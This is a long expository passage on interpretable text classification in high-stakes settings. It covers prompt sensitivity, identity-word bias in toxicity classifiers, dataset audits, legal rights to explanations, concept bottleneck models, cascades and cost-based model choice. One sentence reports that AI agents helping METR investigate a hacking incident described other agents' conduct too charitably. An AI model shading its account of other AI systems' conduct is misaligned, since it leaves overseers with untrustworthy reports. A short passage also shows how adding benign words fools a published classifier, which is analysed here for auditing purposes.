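The hospital can also change a language model's behaviour by accident when it rewords the model's instructions. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) tried ten wordings of each type of prompt on models with 3 to 13 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions, results varied by 20 to 30% across prompts that gave no clear instructions, but by only 2 to 3% across prompts that did. Clear instructions helped less consistently on text classification, and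 for news topics the clearer prompts sometimes did worse. Adding two examples per category helped most reliably. An auditor should therefore treat the exact prompt as part of the model and test the wording in use.

### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

If the hospital's linear model has a large weight on the name of a ward, the auditor can count how many complaints and how many other comments contain that name. The auditor can also remove the ward's comments, retrain the model and see what happens to the weight. Retraining a linear model can take only seconds. Verma's logistic regression took 0.44 seconds to train on 27,177 articles, after 12 seconds of converting them to numbers.

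The same experiment is less conclusive with a fine-tuned network. Verma's DistilBERT took only about six minutes to train, but the result depended on the random starting point. Over five runs on unfamiliar subjects, its average precision was 86.1 with a standard deviation of 5.7. If performance shifted by three points after the auditor removed some texts, the auditor would have to repeat the training several times to tell whether the removal or chance caused the shift.

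The auditor also cannot repeat the pretraining. Yue compared several toxicity classifiers with language models on a public set of comments, and could mark three of the classifiers as trained partly on that set's labels. Outsiders cannot check whether the Claude models in the same comparison were trained on those labels too.

### A toxicity classifier that penalizes identity words

A well-known fault shows how these differences affect an audit. Early toxicity classifiers at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, gave high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced these scores to a dataset of 127,820 labelled comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, because people often used it as an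 insult.

In a linear model, the fault would be visible in the weights. Naive Bayes, for example, gives each word the weight

w = ln(share of toxic comments with the word / share of other comments with the word)

About 9.6% of the comments were toxic, so the published frequencies imply these weights:

| Word | Toxic comments | All comments | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 2.55 |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 1.77 |
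| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.81 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | −0.44 |

The bias is ln(9.6/90.4), or −2.24. If "I" and "am" have zero weight, "I am gay" scores 0.31, a probability of 0.58, and the model flags it. "I am heterosexual" gets a probability of 0.06. Logistic regression would probably give "gay" a smaller weight, because insults in the same comments would account for some of the toxicity. With either model, an auditor could look up the weights of 50 identity words in a few minutes.

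The actual classifier was a convolutional network, an older neural design that looks for short patterns of words, so there were no word weights to look up. Dixon and colleagues instead wrote templates such as "I am a [word] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [word]". Filling in identity words gave them 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. They measured the fault as

Σ |FPR − FPR(t)|

where FPR is the share of all the harmless sentences that the model flags, and FPR(t) is the same share for sentences with identity word t. The sum is zero if the model treats every word alike.

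As a partial fix, the researchers expanded the training data with 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages that contained the affected words. The sum fell by 29%, with almost no effect on performance on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help. The test could detect only faults involving words on the researchers' list.

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained a neural toxicity classifier to rely less on identity words such as "gay". During training, they estimated how much each word contributed to a prediction and penalized the network for any contribution from an identity word. Without the penalty, the network gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. With it, the probabilities were 0.141 and 0.144, and F1 on ordinary comments rose slightly, from 72.8 to 75.2. Replacing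 every identity word with the same placeholder also removed the difference between such sentences, but F1 fell to 60.7.

A fix can also overcorrect. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, examined a version of BERT that its developers had trained to ignore identity words. They replaced its last layer with a linear model that used only a few of the network's internal features, then listed the words that activated each one. Identity words now counted as strong evidence against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences made the simplified network label 74% of them non-toxic, and the original network 62%.

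Anyone who had checked only whether harmless sentences about religion now passed would have concluded that the fix worked. In a linear model, the auditor would see that the word's weight had changed from large and positive to large and negative. Setting the weight to zero removes the word's direct contribution to the score of every text, although retraining may shift the weight to words that often appear with it.

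Current language models have a related problem with reclaimed slurs. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight models on 300 social media posts, each labelled by at least five members of the community concerned. No model agreed reliably with those labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. For some models, the researchers had to count any "unsafe" output as classifying the slur as derogatory, though something else in the post may have triggered it.

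The researchers also tried to correct the models by adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. This worked only for systems that take their policy from the prompt, and it changed the reasons they gave more than their decisions. An auditor of such a fix would therefore have to count how many decisions changed, since the explanations could sound better even if few had.

### A cue that nobody thought to test

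Few people would have thought to test how toxicity classifiers treat the word "you", although identity words were an obvious choice. Yue found that Claude Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among news comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of these groups, respectively. All seven language models in the study flagged harmless comments with second-person words too often.

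This would mislead anyone using the labels for research. Replies deeper in a discussion address other people more often, so toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to Haiku's labels, although it fell slightly according to the crowd's. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two-thirds of the false increase.

A linear model could make the same mistake, since insults often contain "you". But its list of weights would include the word, and an analyst who sorted the words by total contribution would probably notice it because it is so common. Yue needed 1.25 million human-labeled comments to measure the effect precisely, but a smaller study could have found it if someone had thought to count pronouns.

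### Using a linear model to audit a dataset

A linear model can help with an audit even if the hospital plans to use a network. In September 2026, Verma audited the fake-news dataset to find out why classifiers scored nearly perfectly on it. He chose linear models because he could read their weights and delete words one at a time.

A classifier that used only each article's subject label, such as "worldnews" or "left-news", achieved a perfect F1 of 100 because genuine and fake articles had no subject labels in common. The text also gave clues, since the name Reuters appeared in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Nineteen percent of the test articles also occurred word for word in the training data.

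After Verma removed the subject labels, the agency's name and the duplicates, logistic regression still had an F1 of 98.1, only 1.2 points lower than on the unfiltered text. Its weights suggest that it scored this well by using words that reflect how a news agency and a website edit their pages. It counted "said" and the names of weekdays as evidence of a genuine article, and "video", "featured" and "getty" (from a photo agency's credit line) as evidence of a fake.

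Deleting the 1,000 single words with the largest weights lowered F1 only to 92.6. Reading the list showed what kind of cue the model used, but deleting the words didn't remove that cue because the evidence was spread so thinly. Other checks in the audit didn't need readable weights. Any classifier could have exposed the subject labels, and a simple text comparison finds duplicates.

The 20 linear experiments took about 12 minutes on an ordinary processor, so the hospital could easily train a linear model on the same labels before fine-tuning a network on its notes. It could then look for ward names, templates and signatures among the large weights. Finding none wouldn't rule out problems in the network, which can learn cues that depend on word order or layout.

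### What readable weights don't settle

Anyone with enough labelled texts can measure a model's errors by group, even if its weights aren't readable. If a model flags 12% of 400 harmless comments about a group, its true error rate on such comments is probably between 9% and 15%. If it flags none of 300, the true rate could still be about 1%.

The right measure matters as much as having enough texts. In an invented example from Dixon and colleagues, a model scores comments about tall, average and short people, and gives everything about short people a higher score. Within each group, it ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one 93% of the time, so testing the groups separately would not reveal the problem. Across all the comments, the figure is only 79%, because harmless comments about short people outrank many toxic comments about tall people. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias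 with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) presents further measures of this kind, which don't depend on a cut-off, and a large set of real comments labelled by the identities they mention. Real comments are a more realistic test than templates.

All these measurements depend on the human labels. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies, using 13 language models and themselves as the three human coders. Recent models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with one another, and mostly disagreed with them on texts that the humans also disagreed about. An auditor shouldn't automatically count a disagreement with a human label as the model's error.

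A classifier can agree well with human labels overall and still make systematic errors. In Yue's study, Haiku, rating comments from 0 to 100, agreed with the crowd's labels better than the open model Gemma did. But Haiku showed toxicity rising with reply depth, while the crowd's labels and Gemma both showed it falling. An auditor therefore needs to check whether disagreements cluster on one group or one kind of text.

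An auditor also can't prove that a model is fair by reading its weights, since harmless words can stand in for a protected trait. Suppose a hiring classifier gives no weight to "woman" but a weight of −1 to "netball", which appears in 20% of women's applications and 1% of men's. This word lowers women's average score by 0.19 more than men's. The weight shows that "netball" counts against an applicant, but the auditor needs data on the applicants to see that this mostly affects women. Similarly, toxicity classifiers can mistake ordinary African American English for abuse even when the text contains no identity words.

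Publishing the weights also makes a linear model easier to fool. If an abusive comment scores 1.2 and "thanks" has a weight of −0.7, adding "thanks" twice takes the score below zero in a model that uses raw counts. Networks can be fooled in the same way, as the "christianity" test shows, but the attacker has to find the right word by trial and error. How much this matters depends on the task, since a borrower who raises a credit score by paying off debt has probably become a safer customer.

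A company that sells a model may also want to keep it secret, but explanations that list every word's exact contribution would quickly reveal the weights of a linear text model. If the model has 50,000 word weights and each explanation covers 500 new words, 100 explanations reveal them all.

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) proposes a way to protect models made of if-then rules while still explaining their decisions. Suppose a lender rejects anyone with an income under $5,000. Under this method, the lender would tell a rejected 19-year-old that it rejects applicants aged 20 or younger with an income under $5,000. This is true, but it reveals less about how the lender treats everyone else. The software searches for extra conditions that make the explanation cover as few people as possible without making it too long.

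Such an explanation is faithful by the researchers' definition, because it includes every condition of the rule that led to the rejection. It could still mislead the applicant, who might wait until 21 and apply again on the same income. Keeping a model secret conflicts to some extent with telling people what they could change.

### What reasons the law requires

As of December 2026, US credit law and the main EU provisions on automated decisions give people a right to reasons, but none of them requires an interpretable model.

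In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons for the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The regulation's official commentary requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The lender doesn't have to explain how each factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

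Under the commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system may give as its reasons the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. If the system is a linear model, the lender can calculate each shortfall exactly from the factor's weight. A lender that uses a neural network has to estimate the reasons with a method such as SHAP, and bears the risk that they are wrong.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the responsible regulator, said that using complex algorithms doesn't exempt lenders from giving applicants specific reasons. Zhong and colleagues quote its director at the time, Rohit Chopra, as saying that applicants keep their right to a specific explanation even if the company doesn't understand its own algorithm. The bureau can withdraw such guidance, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents on various subjects. Lenders would still owe applicants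 specific reasons without the 2022 guidance, because the duty comes from the Act and Regulation B.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the law requires completely faithful explanations, which would favour interpretable models. That goes further than the text of the regulation, which requires the principal reasons but not the whole calculation. Still, a lender has a legal problem as well as a technical one if it can't show that its reasons are accurate.

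The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit insufficient. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach that result.

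The court said that handing over a complex formula is not enough, so a lender couldn't meet the duty by publishing 50,000 word weights. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company can do this with any model by changing the data and running the model again. The young borrower's explanation might fail such a test, because turning 21 would have changed nothing. A company that claims the information is a trade secret has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

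Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk AI systems, when those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants. The organization using the system must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to describe the model's calculation.

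Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but only to high-risk systems. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed that the rules classifying the listed uses as high-risk won't apply until 2 December 2027. If a bank rejects a loan application in December 2026, the applicant therefore probably can't rely on Article 86 yet and would have to use the data protection rules instead.

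## Neural networks that read, linear models that decide

A lender that must give applicants accurate reasons for its decisions could have a language model read each application and answer a few plain questions, then use a small linear model to add up the answers. The reasons would come from how much each answer contributed to the total. Researchers have tried several ways to divide the work between the two kinds of model, and these differ considerably in how much of the decision a person can check.

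### Ten questions and a weighted sum

Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, describe a program that finds the questions by itself. It uses Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, both to write the questions and to answer them:

1. Haiku sees the categories and some labelled texts, and proposes ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a news item contains sports terms.
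2. Haiku reads every training text and returns ten ones and zeros for it.
3. Logistic regression learns a weight for each feature.
4. The program lists the texts it got wrong and the categories it confused, counts how often each feature occurs in each category, and removes each feature in turn to see how much accuracy falls.
5. Haiku receives these results, keeps the most useful features and replaces the others. The program adopts the new list only if it scores better in cross-validation.

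The search ran for 15 rounds, but nearly all the improvement came from the first few lists the program adopted. On online comments labelled by emotion, the program dropped "Presence of exclamation marks", which occur with many emotions, in favour of a feature for concrete threats, which indicate anger. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | TF-IDF | First ten features | Final ten features | Haiku labels directly |
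|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics | 80.0 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 89.7 |
| GoEmotions, 7 emotions | 31.3 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| HELOC, credit risk | 62.3 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 50.7 |

Each dataset had only 500 texts, 400 for training and 100 for testing, and the researchers averaged the scores over three such splits. The final features' lead over direct labelling on GoEmotions is therefore about two comments in a hundred, which could easily be chance. Their 8-point deficit on AG News is more reliable, because both scores varied little between splits.

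The shortage of labels also lowered TF-IDF's score. Cunha and colleagues' linear support vector machine, trained on all of AG News, scored 91.8, higher than anything in the first row. The ten features can partly make up for missing labels, but they also limit what the model can learn, since ten yes-or-no answers distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, kinds of text. This limit makes the model easier to audit, because a program can print the decision for all 1,024 combinations and an expert can look for any that make no sense.

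### The credit-risk result

HELOC (home equity line of credit) is the dataset from the 2018 FICO competition that Rudin's team entered. Its inputs are numbers from credit reports, which Butler and colleagues wrote out as text. Half of the test applicants were at risk of default. When Haiku labelled the applicants directly, it called about 81% of them "at risk". It gave that label to 80% to 84% of those who were at risk and 74% to 86% of those who were not, so its labels barely distinguished the two groups.

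A count of Haiku's direct labels for each class exposed this failure, and anyone can make that count for any model. Butler and colleagues present the failure as one that overall accuracy hides and readable features expose, but Haiku's direct labels had no readable features. Readable features are useful to a rejected applicant, who can compare them with the credit report and dispute them. The feature with the largest weight, for example, is a revolving debt burden above 40.

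This task also probably didn't need a language model. Most of the final features are numerical thresholds, which a line of code can check without mistakes. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) tested ordinary methods on the HELOC numbers. With 250 training examples, a weighted sum of one-question decision trees was 69.4% accurate, about the same as the final ten features with 400. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ, but TF-IDF was clearly a weak baseline here, since it treats "41" and "42" as unrelated words. The two text datasets are a fairer test of the method, and it doesn't clearly beat asking Haiku for the label on either.

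### Questions about clinical notes

Hospital researchers tried this approach earlier, with questions from experts. In *CHiLL*, McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023) had a radiologist write questions such as "Does this patient have a normal cardiac silhouette?" A language model answered them for each X-ray report, and logistic regression made predictions from the answers. For three other tasks, including predicting readmission, the questions were mainly about common diagnoses. The method did worse than both BERT and TF-IDF with 30,000 words on all four tasks. However, the language model was weak by current standards, and the regression used at most 105 answers.

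Newer models lose less accuracy. *ClinStructor* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) used language models to choose 50 questions and answer them from the admission notes of intensive-care patients. Predicting deaths from the answers instead of the full notes lowered AUC by 0.01 to 0.04, depending on the model. The final prediction came from a fine-tuned language model rather than a sum, so the decision remained opaque. A hospital could still control what that model sees, for example by deleting a question about the patient's sex and checking that no answer gives away the outcome.

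In *Paging Dr. GPT* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini read the discharge summaries of 14,011 heart patients and rated each patient's risk of death, risk of readmission and overall health from 1 to 100. Logistic regression on these three ratings predicted death within a year with an AUC of 0.866, compared with 0.829 for a model that used 70 facts from the patients' records. Combining the ratings with the facts raised the AUC to 0.886.

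But "risk of death" is the judgement the hospital wanted explained. The regression shows how much a rating of 70 counted, but not why the patient got 70. The ratings were also coarse, with more than 99% of patients receiving one of eight values. The researchers first asked specific questions about each organ system, then switched to the three general ones because they predicted equally well. A hospital that wants answers it can check may therefore be able to keep the specific questions without losing accuracy.

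### Can people rely on the answers?

Researchers call this kind of model a concept bottleneck, because every prediction has to pass through a few concepts that people can name. The obvious objection is that people can see how the answers lead to the decision, but still can't see how the neural network produces the answers.

Defenders can reply that people can check the network's answers without understanding how it reached them. A psychiatrist can read the note to see whether it mentions an earlier suicide attempt, even though reading it can't settle whether the patient is at risk. If the answer is wrong, the psychiatrist can correct it and redo the sum. This reply works well for questions with a definite answer, but poorly for matters of taste. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), which applies the method to hate speech, uses simple adjectives as concepts because language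 models can score them well. Two moderators could still disagree about whether a word like "hostile" fits a comment.

An answer can also carry information that its name doesn't describe. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem, known as leakage, in image classifiers, where information that no concept names passes through the bottleneck. With a clinical note, the network might give "mentions an earlier attempt" a probability of 0.4 rather than 0.1 only because the whole note sounds alarming. The regression could then use the difference, and a reader would wrongly attribute it to an earlier attempt. Forcing every answer to be yes or no removes much of this hidden information, but when McInerney and colleagues did this, AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.09.

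Plain mistakes are a more common danger. If each of ten answers is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right for only about 60% of texts (0.95¹⁰). In the HELOC model, one wrong answer about revolving debt changes the odds by a factor of nearly two (e^0.65), and nothing in the sum shows that the answer was wrong. Mistakes during training also distort the weights. In the readmission model of McInerney and colleagues, hardening of the coronary arteries had one of the largest weights, but not when they used the hospital's own diagnosis codes. The researchers therefore suspect that the language model's wrong answers caused the large weight.

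Butler and colleagues accept this and advise measuring the accuracy of the answers separately from that of the final labels. Measuring the answers' accuracy is easier than testing whether an explanation is faithful, because a person can compare each answer with the text. A hospital could have a nurse check 300 answers to each question before using the system, and again whenever the language model changes.

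There is some evidence that showing people the concepts helps them catch a model's errors. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 363 people to tell fraudulent emails from legitimate ones. Some saw a model's label, and others also saw which of six concepts, such as time pressure, the model had detected. People were right 76% of the time without help, 81% with the label and 83% with both the label and the concepts. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. When the model was wrong, however, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

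Another group could correct the concepts and see the label change. This did not make them more accurate on emails, and more than a third never corrected anything. In a second experiment with photographs of sparrows, people were right 88% of the time when they made a correction and 79% when they didn't. The sparrow concepts were visible features, such as a striped chest, which are easier to agree on than whether an email is a "problem alert".

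The method also needs a language-model call for every new text, as direct labelling does, plus about 5,000 calls to find the features. At current prices, cost rarely matters in a high-stakes task, but dependence on a hosted model might. If the hospital stores the ten answers, it can always redo the sum, though a later version of the model might answer the same questions differently. Researchers have tried to avoid these calls. According to *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier system needed several GPT-4 queries per text, which restricted it to 250 texts from each dataset. The newer design trains a network to compute the concept scores without these queries, but a person still has to check the scores against the text.

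### A linear model on a small network's embeddings

Buckmann and Hill (2025), in *Improving text classification*, a Bank of England working paper, propose classifying a text from a neural network's embedding rather than its answer. An earlier version, *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024), gives the details. They surrounded each text with an instruction, such as "Is this tweet ironic? Answer with Yes or No", and passed it to a version of Llama 2 small enough to run locally. They then took the embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers from which the network would have computed its answer, and used logistic regression to learn a weight for each number.

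Across 17 tasks with short texts, this method was 80% accurate on average with 100 labelled examples, compared with 62% for Llama's own answers and 77% for GPT-4's. The average somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because with 100 examples it beat GPT-4 on only six tasks. One of these was recognizing attitudes to atheism, where it was 77% accurate and GPT-4 was 47% accurate. With more labels, it eventually beat GPT-4 on 13 of the 17 tasks. The GPT-4 results date from late 2023, and current models would probably be harder to beat.

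Their argument about labels has held up better. Anyone who uses a language model without training it still needs labelled texts to measure its accuracy. If the model gets 75 of 100 texts right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 17 points wide. A user who labels enough texts to narrow that interval also has enough to train a regression.

Buckmann and Hill also claim that their method gives "stable and sensible explanations". They explain a label by deleting each word in turn and measuring how far the embedding moves relative to the boundary between the classes, because the weights belong to embedding positions without names and can't be read as explanations. They tested this on 30 sentences of financial news in which they had themselves marked the positive and negative words. Models trained on different sets of 30 examples gave similar explanations, which supports the claim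 of stability. The explanations' rank correlation with one author's marks was 0.31 for single words and 0.66 for whole phrases.

Agreement with a person's marks shows that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the model. The deletion scores correctly measure the effect of removing a word, but the same procedure works on a fine-tuned BERT or any other network that the user can run. With a linear last step, training takes little compute and the bank can keep its texts on its own premises, but the decision is no easier to follow.

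### Language models used only in training

A language model can also help to build a linear model and play no part in running it. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, call one such method Aug-GAM. They fine-tune BERT on the task, compute an embedding φ for each word or short phrase separately, and add up the embeddings of all the phrases in a text. Logistic regression on that total learns one list of weights w. Because the total is a sum, the score splits exactly into one number per phrase:

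z = b + w · φ(phrase 1) + w · φ(phrase 2) + …

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "rude" at (2.0, 1.0) and "discourteous" at (1.8, 1.1), and training gave the weights (1.0, 0.5). "Rude" would then add 2.5 to the score and "discourteous" 2.35, even if no labelled complaint contained "discourteous". After training, the developer stores these word scores in a dictionary and no longer needs BERT. The result differs from an ordinary linear text model only in the source of its weights. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

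| Task | TF-IDF | Aug-GAM | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news, 3 classes | 84.9 | 92.8 | 98.0 |
| Film reviews, Rotten Tomatoes | 75.9 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| Film reviews, SST2 | 83.4 | 86.9 | 92.4 |
| Tweets, 6 emotions | 89.2 | 89.5 | 93.6 |

On the first three tasks, Aug-GAM closed 39% to 60% of the gap between TF-IDF and BERT with no loss of readability, but it hardly helped with the tweets. It could also score phrases it had never seen. When a version trained on single words and pairs scored three-word phrases, its scores had a correlation of 0.71 with people's ratings, compared with 0.49 for a bag-of-words model trained directly on three-word phrases.

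An auditor keeps every guarantee of a linear text model except the ability to explain a word's weight by counting the labelled texts that contain it. The weight on "discourteous", for example, no longer comes from those texts. If BERT had learned from the web to place "gay" near insults, the word could get a toxic weight even though nothing in the labelled comments justified it. The auditor could see that weight and set it to zero, but couldn't find where it came from. Such a model is also far too long to read through, since one of the film-review datasets contains 147,426 different three-word phrases.

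CLIPPER, the method that Kumar and colleagues introduce, produces much shorter models. A language model sees up to 100 labelled texts and writes one rule as a small piece of code. CLIPPER then checks the rule on all the training texts and gives it the weight

α = ½ ln(p / q)

where p is the share of all the training texts that are complaints matching the rule, and q is the share that are other comments matching it. (A tiny constant added to both avoids division by zero.) A rule that looks for "waited" near "hours" might match complaints that make up 10% of the texts and other comments that make up 1%. Its weight would be ½ ln 10, or 1.15. The texts that the rule classified correctly then count for less, so the next sample contains more of those it missed. To classify a new comment, the program adds a default score to the weights of the rules that match.

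On five sets of spam messages and reviews, with 750 training texts each, CLIPPER's average error was 16.4%, compared with 26.0% for an older program that searches for the same kind of rule without a language model. Kumar and colleagues credit the language model's background knowledge. Its familiarity with public reviews may also have helped, because CLIPPER's lead was only 1.5 points on a dataset published after the model's training ended. Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with other rule and tree learners. Those learners were weaker than additive models in tests by Singh and colleagues, so CLIPPER may not beat a long list of word weights.

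On tabular data, CLIPPER's models typically had between 5 and 14 rules, about as many as Rudin would put on an index card, and each model cost about four cents to learn. Investigators already write such rules by hand with AI assistance. When the evaluation group METR examined a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents, its researchers worked with AI agents to design simple text patterns that sorted the messages. They also found that AI agents tended to describe other agents' conduct too charitably, a bias that a fixed text pattern can't develop while it runs.

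### Passing on the doubtful cases

In a cascade, the linear model classifies the texts it is confident about and passes the rest to a neural network. Singh and colleagues tested this with Aug-GAM as the linear model and BERT as the network. When Aug-GAM classified the half of the texts it was most confident about, average accuracy was only half a percentage point lower than when BERT classified all of them.

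If the linear model passes on a share r of the texts, the average cost and error are

cost = cost of linear model + r × cost of network

error = (1 − r) × linear error on clear texts + r × network error on doubtful texts

Say the hospital's linear model finds 80% of its notes clear, and that the error rates are as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Clear notes (80%) | Doubtful notes (20%) | All notes |
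|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 2% | 32% | 8% |
| Network | 1% | 16% | 4% |
| Cascade | 2% | 16% | 4.8% |

The cascade removes four-fifths of the linear model's extra errors with a fifth of the network calls. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $0.0038 per note, classifying 100,000 notes costs $76 with the cascade and $380 with the network alone. The cascade also makes 800 more mistakes than the network, so the hospital saves 38 cents per additional mistake. That saving isn't worth the mistakes in medicine, though a social media company with a billion posts a day might accept them.

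In a high-stakes task, a cascade gives an exact sum for 80% of its decisions, which is the better argument for using one. But the network decides the other 20%, which are the borderline cases people are most likely to dispute. The hospital could send those cases to a linear model that weighs ten plain answers instead of to a network that returns only a label. Every decision would then come with a sum, though relying on ten answers might reduce accuracy.

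The linear model's confident mistakes are harder to deal with, especially when the category is rare. A linear model for suicide risk might have a bias of −4, because few patients are at risk. If a note describes the danger entirely in words that the model has no weights for, the note's score stays near −4, a probability of about 1.8%, and the hospital doesn't send it to the network. The hospital can estimate how often this happens by also sending the network a random sample of the notes that the linear model classified confidently. A 1% sample would be 800 notes and cost about $3, and a psychiatrist could read those on which the two models disagree.

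## Choosing a model when errors are costly

A psychiatrist who reads the notes that the two models classify differently can estimate how many patients each model misses. Whether fewer errors justify using a model that is harder to check depends on how much harm the errors cause and what could go wrong without anyone noticing.

### A rule for comparing two models

Each model makes two kinds of error, missed cases and false alarms. The network's gain is the number of each kind that it avoids, times the cost of one such error. Against this gain stand the network's extra running and auditing costs, and the extra loss to expect from faults that nobody notices. The network is the better choice if

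(M_lin − M_net) × m + (A_lin − A_net) × a > K + (p_net × D_net − p_lin × D_lin)

For each model, M is the number of missed cases and A is the number of false alarms. One missed case costs m and one false alarm costs a. K is the extra cost of running and auditing the network. The chance that a model has an unnoticed fault is p, and D is the damage the fault would do. D excludes damage from errors seen in the test, because M and A already count them.

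If the two models make the same errors, the left side is zero, and the linear model is the better choice unless it costs more or a fault in it is more likely to go unnoticed. Rudin's rules cover this case. The choice is harder when the network makes fewer of the errors that matter.

Suppose the hospital screens 10,000 patients' notes a year, and 400 of these patients are at risk. The linear model again finds 320 of them and the network 340, but this time the network also raises 100 more false alarms. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

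| | At risk, flagged | At risk, missed | Not at risk, flagged | Not at risk, cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 320 | 80 | 600 | 9,000 |
| Network | 340 | 60 | 700 | 8,900 |

The linear model has the higher accuracy, 93.2% against 92.4%, because accuracy gives false alarms and missed patients equal weight. The neural network finds 20 more patients but raises 100 more false alarms. If a false alarm takes $100 of a psychiatrist's time and a missed patient costs $20,000, averaged over many who come to no harm and a few who die, the network saves 20 × $20,000 − 100 × $100 = $390,000 compared with the linear model.

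Auditing the network adds $50,000 a year, and running it adds almost nothing. An unnoticed fault, such as a failure to handle a new template, would make either model miss another 100 patients in a year, a loss of $2 million. If the chance of such a fault is 5% for the linear model and 15% for the network, the network's expected loss is higher by 10% of $2 million, or $200,000. After these costs, the network is still $140,000 ahead.

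The next table shows how this result changes with the cost of a missed patient and with how much more likely the network is than the linear model to contain a hidden fault. A negative figure means the linear model is the better choice.

| Cost of a missed patient | Equally likely | 10 points likelier | 20 points likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | −$20,000 | −$40,000 | −$60,000 |
| $6,000 | $60,000 | $0 | −$60,000 |
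| $20,000 | $340,000 | $140,000 | −$60,000 |
| $100,000 | $1,940,000 | $940,000 | −$60,000 |

With a 10-point difference, the network is the better choice only if a missed patient costs more than $6,000. If a missed patient costs $20,000, the network is better only when the difference is below 17 points. At 20 points, the linear model is better whatever a missed patient costs, because the network loses as many patients to faults on average (20% of 100) as it saves in a normal year. High stakes alone therefore don't favour either model, because they multiply both the network's advantage and the damage from its faults.

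A single score such as F1 can't replace this calculation. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 46 language models, none of them recent, found 29 medical conditions in 380 notes. GPT-4 had an F1 of 70.3 and Llama 3.1 70B had 71.2. Their published precision and recall imply that, for every 1,000 conditions present, GPT-4 misses 391 and raises 124 false alarms, while Llama misses 215 and raises 421. Llama's errors do less total harm if a missed condition is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as a false alarm.

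### Calibrated probabilities and referral to a person

The costs also determine the best cut-off. Clearing a note with probability p has an expected cost of p × m, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

p > a / (a + m)

With the hospital's costs, this is 100 / 20,100, or 0.5%, far below the usual cut-off of 50%. If more notes pass this cut-off than the psychiatrists can read, they should read the notes with the highest probabilities first, and the hospital should compare the models on equal numbers of flagged notes. In the example, the linear model flags 920 notes and the network flags 1,040. With another 120 flags, the linear model might find some of the 20 patients it seems to miss.

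A cut-off based on costs works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 2% of the notes given a probability of 2% come from patients at risk. If a model instead gives a probability of 0.3% to notes of which 2% come from patients at risk, it would clear them all, even though they are worth reading. Developers can correct the probabilities by comparing them with the true labels on texts the model was not trained on, but they have to repeat the correction when the notes or the patients change.

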